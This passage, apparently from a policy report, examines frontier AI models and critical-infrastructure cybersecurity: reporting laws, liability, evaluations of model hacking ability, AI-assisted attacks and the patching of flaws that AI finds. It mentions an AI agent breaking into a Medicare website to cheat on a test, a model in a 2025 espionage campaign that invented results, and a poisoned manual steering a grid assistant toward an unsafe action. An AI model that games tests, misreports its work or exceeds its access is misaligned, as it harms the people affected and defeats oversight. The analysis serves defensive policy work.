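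Suppose attackers later get into one of those banks in a way the officials had warned about. Shareholders could sue the directors for ignoring the warning, because boards are expected under Delaware company law to notice serious warnings and act on them. Investors could complain that the bank's public filings left out a risk its chief executive had heard about from the Treasury secretary. Shah adds that the Federal Trade Commission could call the bank's security unreasonable, but this threat is weaker than he suggests because the commission's governing law largely exempts banks. In any of these cases, a court would have to reconstruct the warning from people's memories.

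He proposes that the financial regulators and CISA issue joint guidance with this procedure:

1. The agencies announce in advance what would justify a briefing. They would need a credible assessment that a model finds or exploits flaws far better than earlier tools, evidence that it has done so on software the institutions use, and a judgement that ordinary channels are inadequate.
2. They specify who must attend. This would include at least the chief executives of systemically important banks and similar financial firms, and of major energy and healthcare organisations.
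3. They write a confidential summary and send it to everyone who attended within a set period.
4. Each organisation gives the summary to its board's risk committee, records what it decided to do, and uses the findings in its regular risk assessments.

The proposal would cost little and would not need an act of Congress. It would also help an engineer who has to turn her chief executive's account of a meeting into a list of tasks. But its minimum list of participants leaves out telecom and water companies, and the proposal does not address cases like Medicare, where the government was the one waiting for a call.

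Agencies may resist, because litigants can demand written records and officials can be held to what they wrote. Shah replies that existing confidentiality rules for bank supervision would protect the summary, and that company lawyers are already writing their own versions of what the officials meant. The confidentiality argument works for banks, but a power company's copy might not have the same protection, because bank examiners do not supervise power companies.

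### Should AI itself be critical infrastructure?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the US government to make AI its 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists what the new sector would include: frontier models and their weights, data centres, specialised chips and the systems for testing models. The group argues that many other sectors depend on the same few models, so one attack could spread across several sectors. Iranian drones have already hit data centres owned by Amazon.

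Designation brings priority and practical help, often free, including incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence. This is useful to a bank that relies on a frontier model to watch its network, because the model would be better protected. But the help mainly protects AI companies from attackers. The Medicare case was about protecting everyone else from an AI company's agent, and designation would help with that only if it came with duties.

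Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to be designated critical infrastructure eventually, in either a new sector or an existing one. He also predicts that departments will fight over which of them leads. The space and cloud computing industries have asked for designation too, and CISA is already responsible for eight sectors with a depleted staff. A sensible first step would be to confirm that frontier developers belong to the existing IT sector. House Republicans have introduced a bill that would write CISA's responsibility for that sector into law, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

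### How mandatory reporting could backfire

Law changes more slowly than AI. Congress passed its reporting law eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and operators' duties will start about five years after it passed. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, and companies objected to its scope, cost and overlap with other reporting duties. By contrast, OpenAI changed its procedures within weeks of the Medicare scandal. A legislature that defined AI incidents in 2024 would probably have thought about chatbots giving dangerous advice, but not about agents breaking into a government website to cheat on a test.

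Legal liability also makes people careful about what they write down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on interviews with people who investigate breaches, found that lawyers who fear lawsuits often keep investigators' conclusions from circulating and sometimes tell them not to write a report at all. The engineers who need to fix the problem may then have no written account of what caused it. Similarly, an AI developer has less reason to search hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches in the first place if every one it finds means a fine.

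A collection of reports about weak systems is worth stealing. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything, but it had to warn the companies. Dozens of security specialists had raised this danger in a 2023 open letter about the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act, which would make manufacturers report within 24 hours any flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Frontier models add to the danger, because a thief who steals even a vague description of a flaw can have a model search for the details.

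These objections are serious, but they apply only to some kinds of law. A legislature can set the basic duty in a statute and leave definitions and deadlines to a code that experts revise each year, as the EU has partly done. It can also keep dangerous details out of the reports. To check its systems, the Australian government needed to know which site the agent had entered, when it had done so and what it had read. A working exploit can go only to the supplier until a patch exists. The final version of the EU's act keeps the 24-hour deadline but lets authorities delay, for security reasons, passing a report to other countries.

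Getting companies to report candidly is harder, because the threat of punishment that makes them report also makes them fear the consequences of reporting.

### Legal protection for those who report

One compromise is to penalise developers that conceal breaches and protect the reports of those that disclose them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses 10 if a breach becomes public, and that outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of discovering it. Without either measure, the developer expects to lose 3 by staying silent and 10 by reporting, so it stays silent.

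| Law | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | Silence |
| Penalty of 20 for concealment | 9 | 10 | Silence |
| Protection that cuts the cost of reporting to 4 | 3 | 4 | Silence |
| Both | 9 | 4 | Reporting |

A penalty above about 23 would work by itself, but it would give the developer even more reason not to look for breaches. Protection lets the legislature get the same result with a smaller penalty.

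The American law of 2022 both requires companies to report and protects those that do. CISA can issue a subpoena to a company that fails to report. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report or use the report as evidence against it, but victims can still sue over the breach itself with evidence from elsewhere. This is reasonable, because a company that left its systems open to attack should not escape responsibility by reporting the breach.

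Aviation has a similar system for near misses. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though not for a crime or an accident. NASA does not regulate pilots, so they are not reporting to the agency that can take away their licence. Britain could adapt this for its near-miss scheme by having AISI receive the reports, as long as AISI did not also become the regulator.

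Investigators can also work without punishing anyone. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would create a board inside CISA to investigate major incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. An earlier review board existed only by executive order, and the administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telecom companies. A board created by statute would be harder to get rid of.

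Most voluntary sharing in the United States depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies monitor their networks and exchange details of threats with one another and the government without breaking wiretapping law or facing lawsuits, but it does not require them to share. It also does not protect sharing with foreign governments, so it would not have protected OpenAI for warning Australia. Allies who want faster warnings from American developers have good reason to ask Congress to change the law.

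Congress is struggling even to keep the cyber information-sharing law in force, and has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). In September a stopgap measure moved its expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks and utilities want the law's protections extended through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

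On 3 December, senators were still negotiating the package that might carry the defence bill and had not published its text (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). That was eight days before the deadline, and a bank's lawyers could not tell its security team whether the protection would still exist the following week.

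## How much danger the models add for banks, power grids and telecom networks

Export controls, fallback models and reporting laws all have drawbacks, and how far a country should go with them depends on how much worse frontier models make attacks on its infrastructure. Some of the evidence comes from tests of what a model can do in a prepared setting. Records of real attacks show what attackers have done with models so far, though investigators often cannot tell which tools an attacker used. Officials also publish judgements that may draw on secret intelligence, so outsiders cannot fully check them.

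### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The best-known test is The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI built and that British and American testers also used on Kimi K3. The network has about 20 computers in four zones. The model starts with a foothold inside and can use up to 100 million tokens to complete the 32 steps to control of the whole network.

No model finished every step until April 2026, when Mythos Preview did in 3 of 10 attempts. In AISI's evaluation, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of April, GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) describes this as a sign that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

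The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the results in May, along with a higher figure for GPT-5.5. The table also covers Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, as first tested | 3 of 10 | Never finished |
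| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Never finished |

Epoch AI says the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners was much stronger. People who disagreed in the spring about whether Mythos was exceptional were sometimes talking about different versions. A government that tests a model only once may therefore underestimate the version that users get later.

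In a test of only ten attempts, a model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time in the long run would finish three times or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six times or more another quarter. Luck could therefore explain part of the gap between the two versions, and the initial one-attempt gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is almost no evidence that either is more capable. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

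AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tasks are now too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

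### The price of an attempt

Woodward and Rogoyski summarise figures that the British NCSC published on 30 March. The strongest models open to the public could at first hardly begin a lifelike practice attack, but a year and a half later they got more than halfway through it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65.

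At that price, a gang could make a thousand attempts for £65,000. But no public model available in March would have completed the attack, and the models were especially bad at managing several processes at once. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight days later.

AISI's July comparison gives a similar price for a full run of The Last Ones, about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A run with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got as far as Opus 4.5, cost about $46. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but did not get as far. An attacker who can afford many failed runs may prefer a cheaper, less capable model.

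### Networks that nobody defends

Unlike The Last Ones, a bank has staff and software watching for intruders, so an alarm at step 5 may end an attack that would otherwise reach step 32. The model also starts inside the test network, whereas a real attacker must first get in, which is often hard. Tests with defenders are difficult to run fairly, partly because commercial monitoring software blocks some actions automatically and can change its behaviour during a trial.

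There is some evidence that defenders would make a large difference. The NCSC found in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on tests the security firm ran with OpenAI, compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra was much better at planning and completing long attacks, with an average success rate of 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. On tasks that tested evasion, it scored 52 per cent and Sol scored 51. If that result holds more generally, models have become much better at breaking into systems without becoming better at avoiding detection.

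Other results are more worrying for defenders. In December two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the consultancy Booz Allen tested models on a defended network and scored them from the network's security logs. Only Claude Mythos gained full control, but Booz Allen gave the models none of the supporting software that real attackers would use. The firm sells security services and is a partner in Anthropic's infrastructure programme, so its finding needs independent confirmation.

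Irregular also tested the models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and on an up-to-date mobile device. It also found one in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a protection that an attacker would normally have to defeat as well. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both this and AISI's December result can be true if the institute's network, though hardened, still had weaknesses that Irregular's toughest targets lacked.

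AISI also reports finding a real weakness in its own systems. In a two-week exercise, its staff used frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform and found a mistake in the cloud settings that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The staff had set up the search and wanted it to succeed, and an intruder could not count on that help. Still, if a security institute missed a mistake like this, a busy telecom company has probably missed several.

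### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that was the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack outside a laboratory. The roughly thirty targets included financial and chemical companies, technology firms and government agencies. Woodward and Rogoyski write that human operators stepped in at only a few points, and that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The new elements were how the group organised the work and how much of it the model did.

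The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the hackers had to check its work. That slowed them down, but newer models may be more accurate.

The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but that share doesn't measure how much danger it added. People still chose the targets and built the system that directed the model, and they broke into only a few organisations. Nobody knows how many the same group would have broken into by hand. If it would also have been only a few, the model saved the hackers effort but caused little extra harm to the victims.

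These figures come from Anthropic. The company could see what its model was doing, which gave it better evidence than most investigators have, but it also benefits when people believe its models are powerful. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that developers can gain publicity by announcing that their models are dangerous. Anthropic probably did not invent the campaign, since the disclosure revealed that its safeguards had failed. It is harder to rule out that the company overestimated how much of the work the model did.

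### Attacks in 2026

The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. In several sectors, attackers used software that lets a model plan an attack, run ordinary hacking tools and adjust after a failure. Some of the attacks took services down or gave the intruders a foothold. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the software made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave them no ability that ordinary hackers lacked. CISA's findings in the United States that September closely match these.

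At least one attack campaign did not fit the pattern of exploiting old weaknesses. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. One campaign doesn't establish a trend, but it does show that attackers have begun to use models for more than finding organisations with unpatched systems.

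The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, became the best-known case of the autumn. Staff detected it on the evening of 26 November and took services offline. Two days later the department confirmed "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Payments continued, but the department needed 600 extra staff to answer phones, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

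The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the attack's speed and nature "does indicate" the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Downing Street said only that the speed and nature suggested AI had been used, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*.

Officials have credited AI but have not said what it did. They may have evidence they cannot publish. The reason they gave in public, speed, is weak because ordinary automated tools are fast too. WannaCry spread around the world within a day in 2017. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) lists what was still unknown on 1 December, including how the attackers got in and which agency had made the assessment. It also reports that Canada made a similar claim about a breach of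 its export-permit system.

The British and Canadian cases involved government systems, so they offer little evidence about whether a model could stop a bank's payments or cut off electricity. The British press also reported hacks that autumn that made meat suppliers' fridges heat up overnight, but did not link them to AI. Attacks in 2026 did not necessarily involve AI just because models were available.

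### What officials expect

Officials in different countries broadly agree on how AI is changing cyberattacks. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) warned in April that attackers could exploit newly found flaws faster and on a larger scale. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, Britain's NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones. The British and American reports from the autumn fit that forecast well.

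The NCSC was more specific on 3 November, when it said that AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of 80 to 90 per cent. Pylas wrote that Britain "will probably face" AI attacks on its infrastructure, which makes the forecast sound less certain and much broader. A ransomware attack on a water company's billing system that used a little AI-written code would fulfil the NCSC's prediction even if the water supply was unaffected.

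In *AI cyberattack on UK is inevitable, warns AI minister*, Ingham (2026) reports that Narayan, the AI minister, has gone further and called a major AI-powered attack on Britain "inevitable". He gave no date and did not define "major", so no one could disprove his prediction.

The NCSC has offered some reassurance alongside its warnings, although agency heads have an incentive to warn too much because the public will forgive a false alarm more easily than a missed attack. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke in November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", according to ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*. Earlier in the year he had said that models' ability to find flaws "can ultimately be a good thing for our cyber security", The Record reported. His colleague Paul Chichester reminded defenders that "attackers aren't omnipotent".

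### Banks, electricity and telecoms compared

The same model adds different dangers in each sector:

| Sector | What limits the damage | What spreads it | Most relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Large security teams; payments that staff can correct later | Shared suppliers and payment networks | Attacks on defended networks |
| Electricity | Manual control; equipment that differs between sites | Old devices; plants that cannot stop for repairs | Cooling Tower |
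| Telecoms | Spare routes; engineers on call | Common equipment; other sectors' traffic | Flaws found in real devices |

Tests without defenders probably exaggerate the danger most for large banks, which can pay people to watch their networks all night. But large banks are vulnerable because they depend on one another. In November 2023 ransomware hit an American unit of the Chinese bank ICBC that settled trades in US government bonds. Other firms disconnected from it, and staff had to send settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. Models add the most danger if they find a flaw in software that many banks run, because attackers could then disrupt many banks at once. Ingham reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has called for more rigorous testing of advanced models amid such concerns about banks and payments.

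Electricity companies have older equipment, but attackers need more than a stolen password to cause a blackout. Russian hackers spent months inside Ukrainian power companies before they cut power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A model could shorten the months of preparation, but engineers could still close the breakers. However, a company that has automated its substations may have fewer engineers to send.

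Cooling Tower is the test closest to this kind of attack. Mythos Preview first failed because it got stuck in the office-IT part of the simulation, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did too. Neither model reached the industrial controls, so these failures did not show that the controls were safe. The newer Mythos version then succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. That result gives grid operators a reason to test their own systems, but it comes from one simulated plant with no staff, so it does not mean that a real grid has a 30 per cent chance of being lost to an attack.

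An attacker may not need to reach an operator's control systems to stop its service. In 2021 ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut down the pipeline for five days as a precaution. The DWP also turned off its services. Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio told ITPro that such shutdowns are often a "symptom of limited containment", because an organisation has to stop everything when it can't be sure how far an intruder has got. An operator that can isolate one part of its network is less vulnerable to a faster attacker.

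Telecom networks are usually well staffed, but they use only a few makes of equipment, and everyone else relies on their service. Chinese hackers who broke into several American telecom companies in 2024 relied largely on publicly known flaws in network devices. In December 2023, Russian hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cutting off service to about 24 million customers and disabling some card terminals and air-raid sirens. Neither attack needed a frontier model, but a model that finds flaws in real devices, as GPT-6 Astra did in Irregular's tests, could give less skilled groups a way into similar networks.

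### Danger from operators' own use of models

Staff can also create risks by using public AI tools at work without permission. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. All but one reported such use, and at some the users included administrators with special access to the organisation's systems. An engineer who pastes a network diagram into a chatbot may give an outside company details that an attacker would want. The interviewees reported no major incidents and no use of these tools to run safety-critical equipment, though they could only describe what they had noticed.

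More dangerous uses may follow. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator has an approved AI assistant that reads manuals and maintenance notes. An intruder alters one of those documents, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. If a tired operator accepts it, the intruder has affected the grid without touching its controls. Requiring a second engineer to approve the assistant's recommendations can reduce this risk.

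### Small operators that were not worth attacking

Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that AI adds the most danger for what they call trailing-edge organisations, which have old software, few security staff and slow repairs. Many avoided harm despite these weaknesses because attacking them was not profitable.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could change. Suppose an attack on a small utility succeeds one time in 20 and brings a ransom of £20,000, so an attempt is worth £1,000 on average. If the attempt takes £2,000 of a hacker's time, the hacker loses £1,000 on average and will look elsewhere. If a model does the work at the NCSC's figure of £65, the hacker gains £935 on average, and the utility becomes worth attacking. If an attempt on a large bank is worth £50,000 on average, it was already worthwhile at £2,000, so the lower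 cost changes little.

A gang still needs people to negotiate ransoms and move the money. It pays for most of that work only after a break-in succeeds, so the utility remains a profitable target. But a shortage of negotiators could limit how many victims a gang can handle at once. That limit would not apply to a hostile state or to hackers who only want to cause damage.

Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to produce exploits sooner. If so, a small utility that becomes as good as today's best-defended companies may still be too slow. Their argument is a prediction based on costs and incentives, made before most of the 2026 evidence existed. The NCSC's description of cheap, persistent attacks on old weaknesses fits that prediction, but it does not show whether small operators have suffered more than large ones.

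### Evidence that would settle the question

To measure the added danger directly, researchers could recruit teams of similarly skilled hackers, give half the teams a frontier model and have all of them attack copies of the same defended payment network or substation. The difference in success rates between the two groups would be the model's contribution. If the model raised the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 80 attempts in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing the effect from luck. AISI usually runs ten attempts, without a human comparison group. It plans to fix the biggest weakness of its simulations by adding active defences.

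Better records of real attacks would help too. For each serious break-in, investigators could publish whether the flaw was already known, how long the intruder went unnoticed, whether a service stopped and what evidence they have of AI use. Burnham has ordered an investigation and an expert-led review of the DWP attack. Publishing those four facts about it would make the case far more informative. A count of AI-assisted attacks would not be enough, because it will rise as investigators learn to look for them.

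The kind of attack matters more than the number of attacks when governments decide how to respond. If known groups are still breaking into neglected systems, but faster, governments have a strong case for spending on basic security and a weaker one for restricting models. The case for restriction would be much stronger if a group with no record of finding new flaws used a new flaw to shut down a well-defended bank or grid operator.

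## Whether access to the models leads to repaired systems

Giving defenders access to the models protects people only if somebody confirms the flaws they find, suppliers patch them and operators install the patches before attackers strike. There is a lot of public data from 2026 on discovery, less on repair and very little on installation.

### Who can hold up a repair

| Step | Who does it | What delays it |
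|---|---|---|
| Checking the report | The finder, then the supplier or the software's maintainers | False alarms, duplicates, too few specialists |
| Writing the patch | The supplier or the maintainers | Volunteers' limited time; no supplier left |
| Passing the patch on | Makers of other products that contain the faulty software | Working out which products contain it, and testing each one |
| Installing it | The operator or its contractor | Planned outages, safety tests, supplier approval |

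Models have made finding software flaws quicker than confirming them. Forescout, a security company, used a tool built around Anthropic's Claude models to search ten TCP/IP stacks, the software components that let devices communicate over a network. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation took another 80, according to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026). The company started with 362 findings and confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown. Model use cost at most about $2,300. The tool saved a great deal of work, since a similar investigation in 2020 and 2021 needed roughly nine months of manual code analysis.

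*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes another effort, in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. If the companies had forwarded every finding, the projects would have had to sort them themselves.

Before a patch for a TCP/IP stack can reach a building's heating controls, the controls' manufacturer has to find out which of its products contain the stack, add the patch to its own software and publish a new version. Siemens identified affected controllers in three of its product lines, while other manufacturers were still investigating in November.

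Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British government departments found more than 400 flaws at hackathons with frontier models and had patched hundreds by mid-June. A department that runs its own website can order the repair the same day, while a power company that finds a flaw in its router has to wait for the manufacturer.

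### The European reviews

In November ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU institutions' networks, reported that they had used several AI models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95 per cent of them, according to OpenAI, which supplied some of the models. This is good evidence that AI reports need not be mostly false alarms. The agencies tested source code, not live applications, according to a report in The Defiant that Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) cites. Other protections may therefore make some of the confirmed flaws hard to reach in a real installation.

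The 95 per cent covers only the issues that maintainers assessed. Fox and Lion's summary doesn't give how many issues the models raised in total or how many maintainers fixed. If the models raised 100 issues, maintainers had dealt with nearly all of them, but if they raised 1,000, more than 900 were still waiting and the 88 may have been the most convincing. The research team FuzzingBrain has published a fuller count for its own AI system, which found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36.

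ENISA has one small, known success. Earlier in the year, it used an OpenAI model to examine an EU software project and found four flaws, all of which now have fixes. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program did not check whether an account-recovery link had already been used, so an attacker could reuse it to reset the password and take over the account, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*.

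On 5 September, CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, published six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Small internet providers use many of these routers. The team used OpenAI's models to suggest possible flaws, then tested each suggestion on real systems, Clubic reports. According to OpenAI, the work also included checking the fixes against observed attacks. This matters because a patch can block the exploit in the original report but miss a variation that attackers use.

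Owners still have to update their routers, and MikroTik's history is discouraging. The company patched another RouterOS flaw in April 2018, but by August criminals had taken over about 200,000 routers that still ran the old software and used them in a scheme to mine cryptocurrency. CERT Polska's work will count as a success for model access once most owners of affected routers have installed the new version.

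### Project Glasswing after seven months

Anthropic publishes running totals for Project Glasswing. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, analysed the update of 2 November, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported his results. The counts are Anthropic's own:

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Number |
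|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's count | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those listed: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Of those listed: withdrawn | 419 |
| Of those listed: not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Of those listed: reported, with no public fix | 4,866 |
| Of those listed: fixed | 217 |

The 217 fixes are about 0.6 per cent of all the flaws Anthropic counts as found, and about 4 per cent of those that maintainers know about. The second figure is fairer to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. In June, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, or about 6 per cent, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Over the next five months, maintainers received roughly 3,500 more reports and patched 120 more flaws.

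Some of this gap exists because maintainers had received many of the reports only a few weeks earlier. Maintainers may also have made some repairs without telling Anthropic, and partners such as Microsoft can fix their own products without the fixes appearing in a public list. The figure of 217 therefore probably undercounts the repairs that Glasswing led to. But Garrity found that Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between September and November and marked only 15 as fixed in the same period. Record-keeping delays would have to be very long to explain that difference.

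Anthropic has also had trouble with its part of the work. By 8 October it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It claims that 94.2 per cent of the findings are real, but Garrity questions this figure because he cannot tell how the company treats duplicates and withdrawn reports. A duplicate may well describe a real flaw, but it adds no protection beyond the patch people were already going to get.

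Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI supports, has done better. Trail of Bits, the security firm that publishes its results, had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases by late August. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23 per cent, and another 213 proposed fixes were waiting for a decision. The firm sends patches as well as reports, so maintainers often have to review a repair rather than write one. The comparison is rough, because the two programmes chose different software and the bugs may differ in severity. Still, it suggests that AI developers who want more repairs should pay people to write them.

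Neither programme's total shows how much danger it removed. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck research finding that attackers were known to have used about 1 per cent of the flaws AI had discovered. That figure may be low, because attackers had had little time to use the newer flaws and some attacks go undetected. But *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reported that half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine. How much a few hundred repairs matter therefore depends on whether they include the flaws that attackers would have chosen.

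### Reports that nobody has checked

On 8 October Anthropic also launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. Claude scans a project's code periodically and sends the maintainers reports that describe each suspected flaw, how an attacker could exploit it and how to fix it. Sabin reported that some reports may be wrong because no person reviews them first. Anthropic has separately sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk.

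This shifts the reviewing from Anthropic, which is short of reviewers, to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said on 6 November that he had received 45 reports through Glasswing. He had analysed 34, partly with OSS Scanner. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

A wrong vulnerability report can take longer to deal with than a correct one, because it is often harder to show that code can't be exploited than to confirm that it can. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, and 43 led to a published flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. OpenSSL's engineers had to read and answer the rest too. Reports and enquiries to its security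 address rose from about nine a month in 2025 to as many as 70.

Maintainers can also receive too many accurate reports. Stenberg said in April that worthless AI reports had stopped being a problem for curl and that the share of confirmed flaws had risen above its 2024 level. But he expected the large number of good reports to overload maintainers further, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

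Many vulnerability reports are duplicates. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Researchers who use different models seem to find mostly different flaws. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) reports that the security vendor Echo ran models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai on the same open-source code and had 121 distinct potential issues after filtering. The three models had only one issue in common, and 100 came from a single model. If this holds more widely, ten people who scan a project with the same model will mostly report duplicates, and a project that has fixed everything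 one model found may still be open to an attacker who uses another.

Maintainers have to ask for OSS Scanner's scans, and a suggested fix may save them work. This is probably a good offer for a project with paid staff. A volunteer with two free evenings a week has less reason to accept it, and the software they maintain may be part of a bank's payment system.

Companies that depend on such software can take over some of the work. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, suggests in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that these companies should pay for professional help sorting reports and give expert employees time to fix flaws. The financial industry's open-source forum set up an alliance in June as part of a wider effort to speed up repairs. Banks have more money for this than volunteers do, and they would benefit directly.

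### Why a power company cannot patch as a bank does

A power company has several reasons to install patches more slowly than a bank. A bank can usually test a patch on a copy of its payment system, install it on a quiet weekend and restore the old version within minutes if something breaks. It can often update one server while another carries the traffic.

A substation router may carry the signals engineers use to check whether a line is overloaded. The power company can safely restart it to install a fix only when other equipment can take over or when that part of the grid is already down for maintenance. American nuclear plants stop to refuel only every 18 to 24 months, and some work has to wait for those planned outages.

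**Safety tests.** A patch that works correctly can still have dangerous effects on the equipment around it. In March 2008 an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated an office computer that exchanged data with the control system. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system. The plant's safety systems registered the missing values as a drop in cooling water and shut down the reactor for 48 hours.

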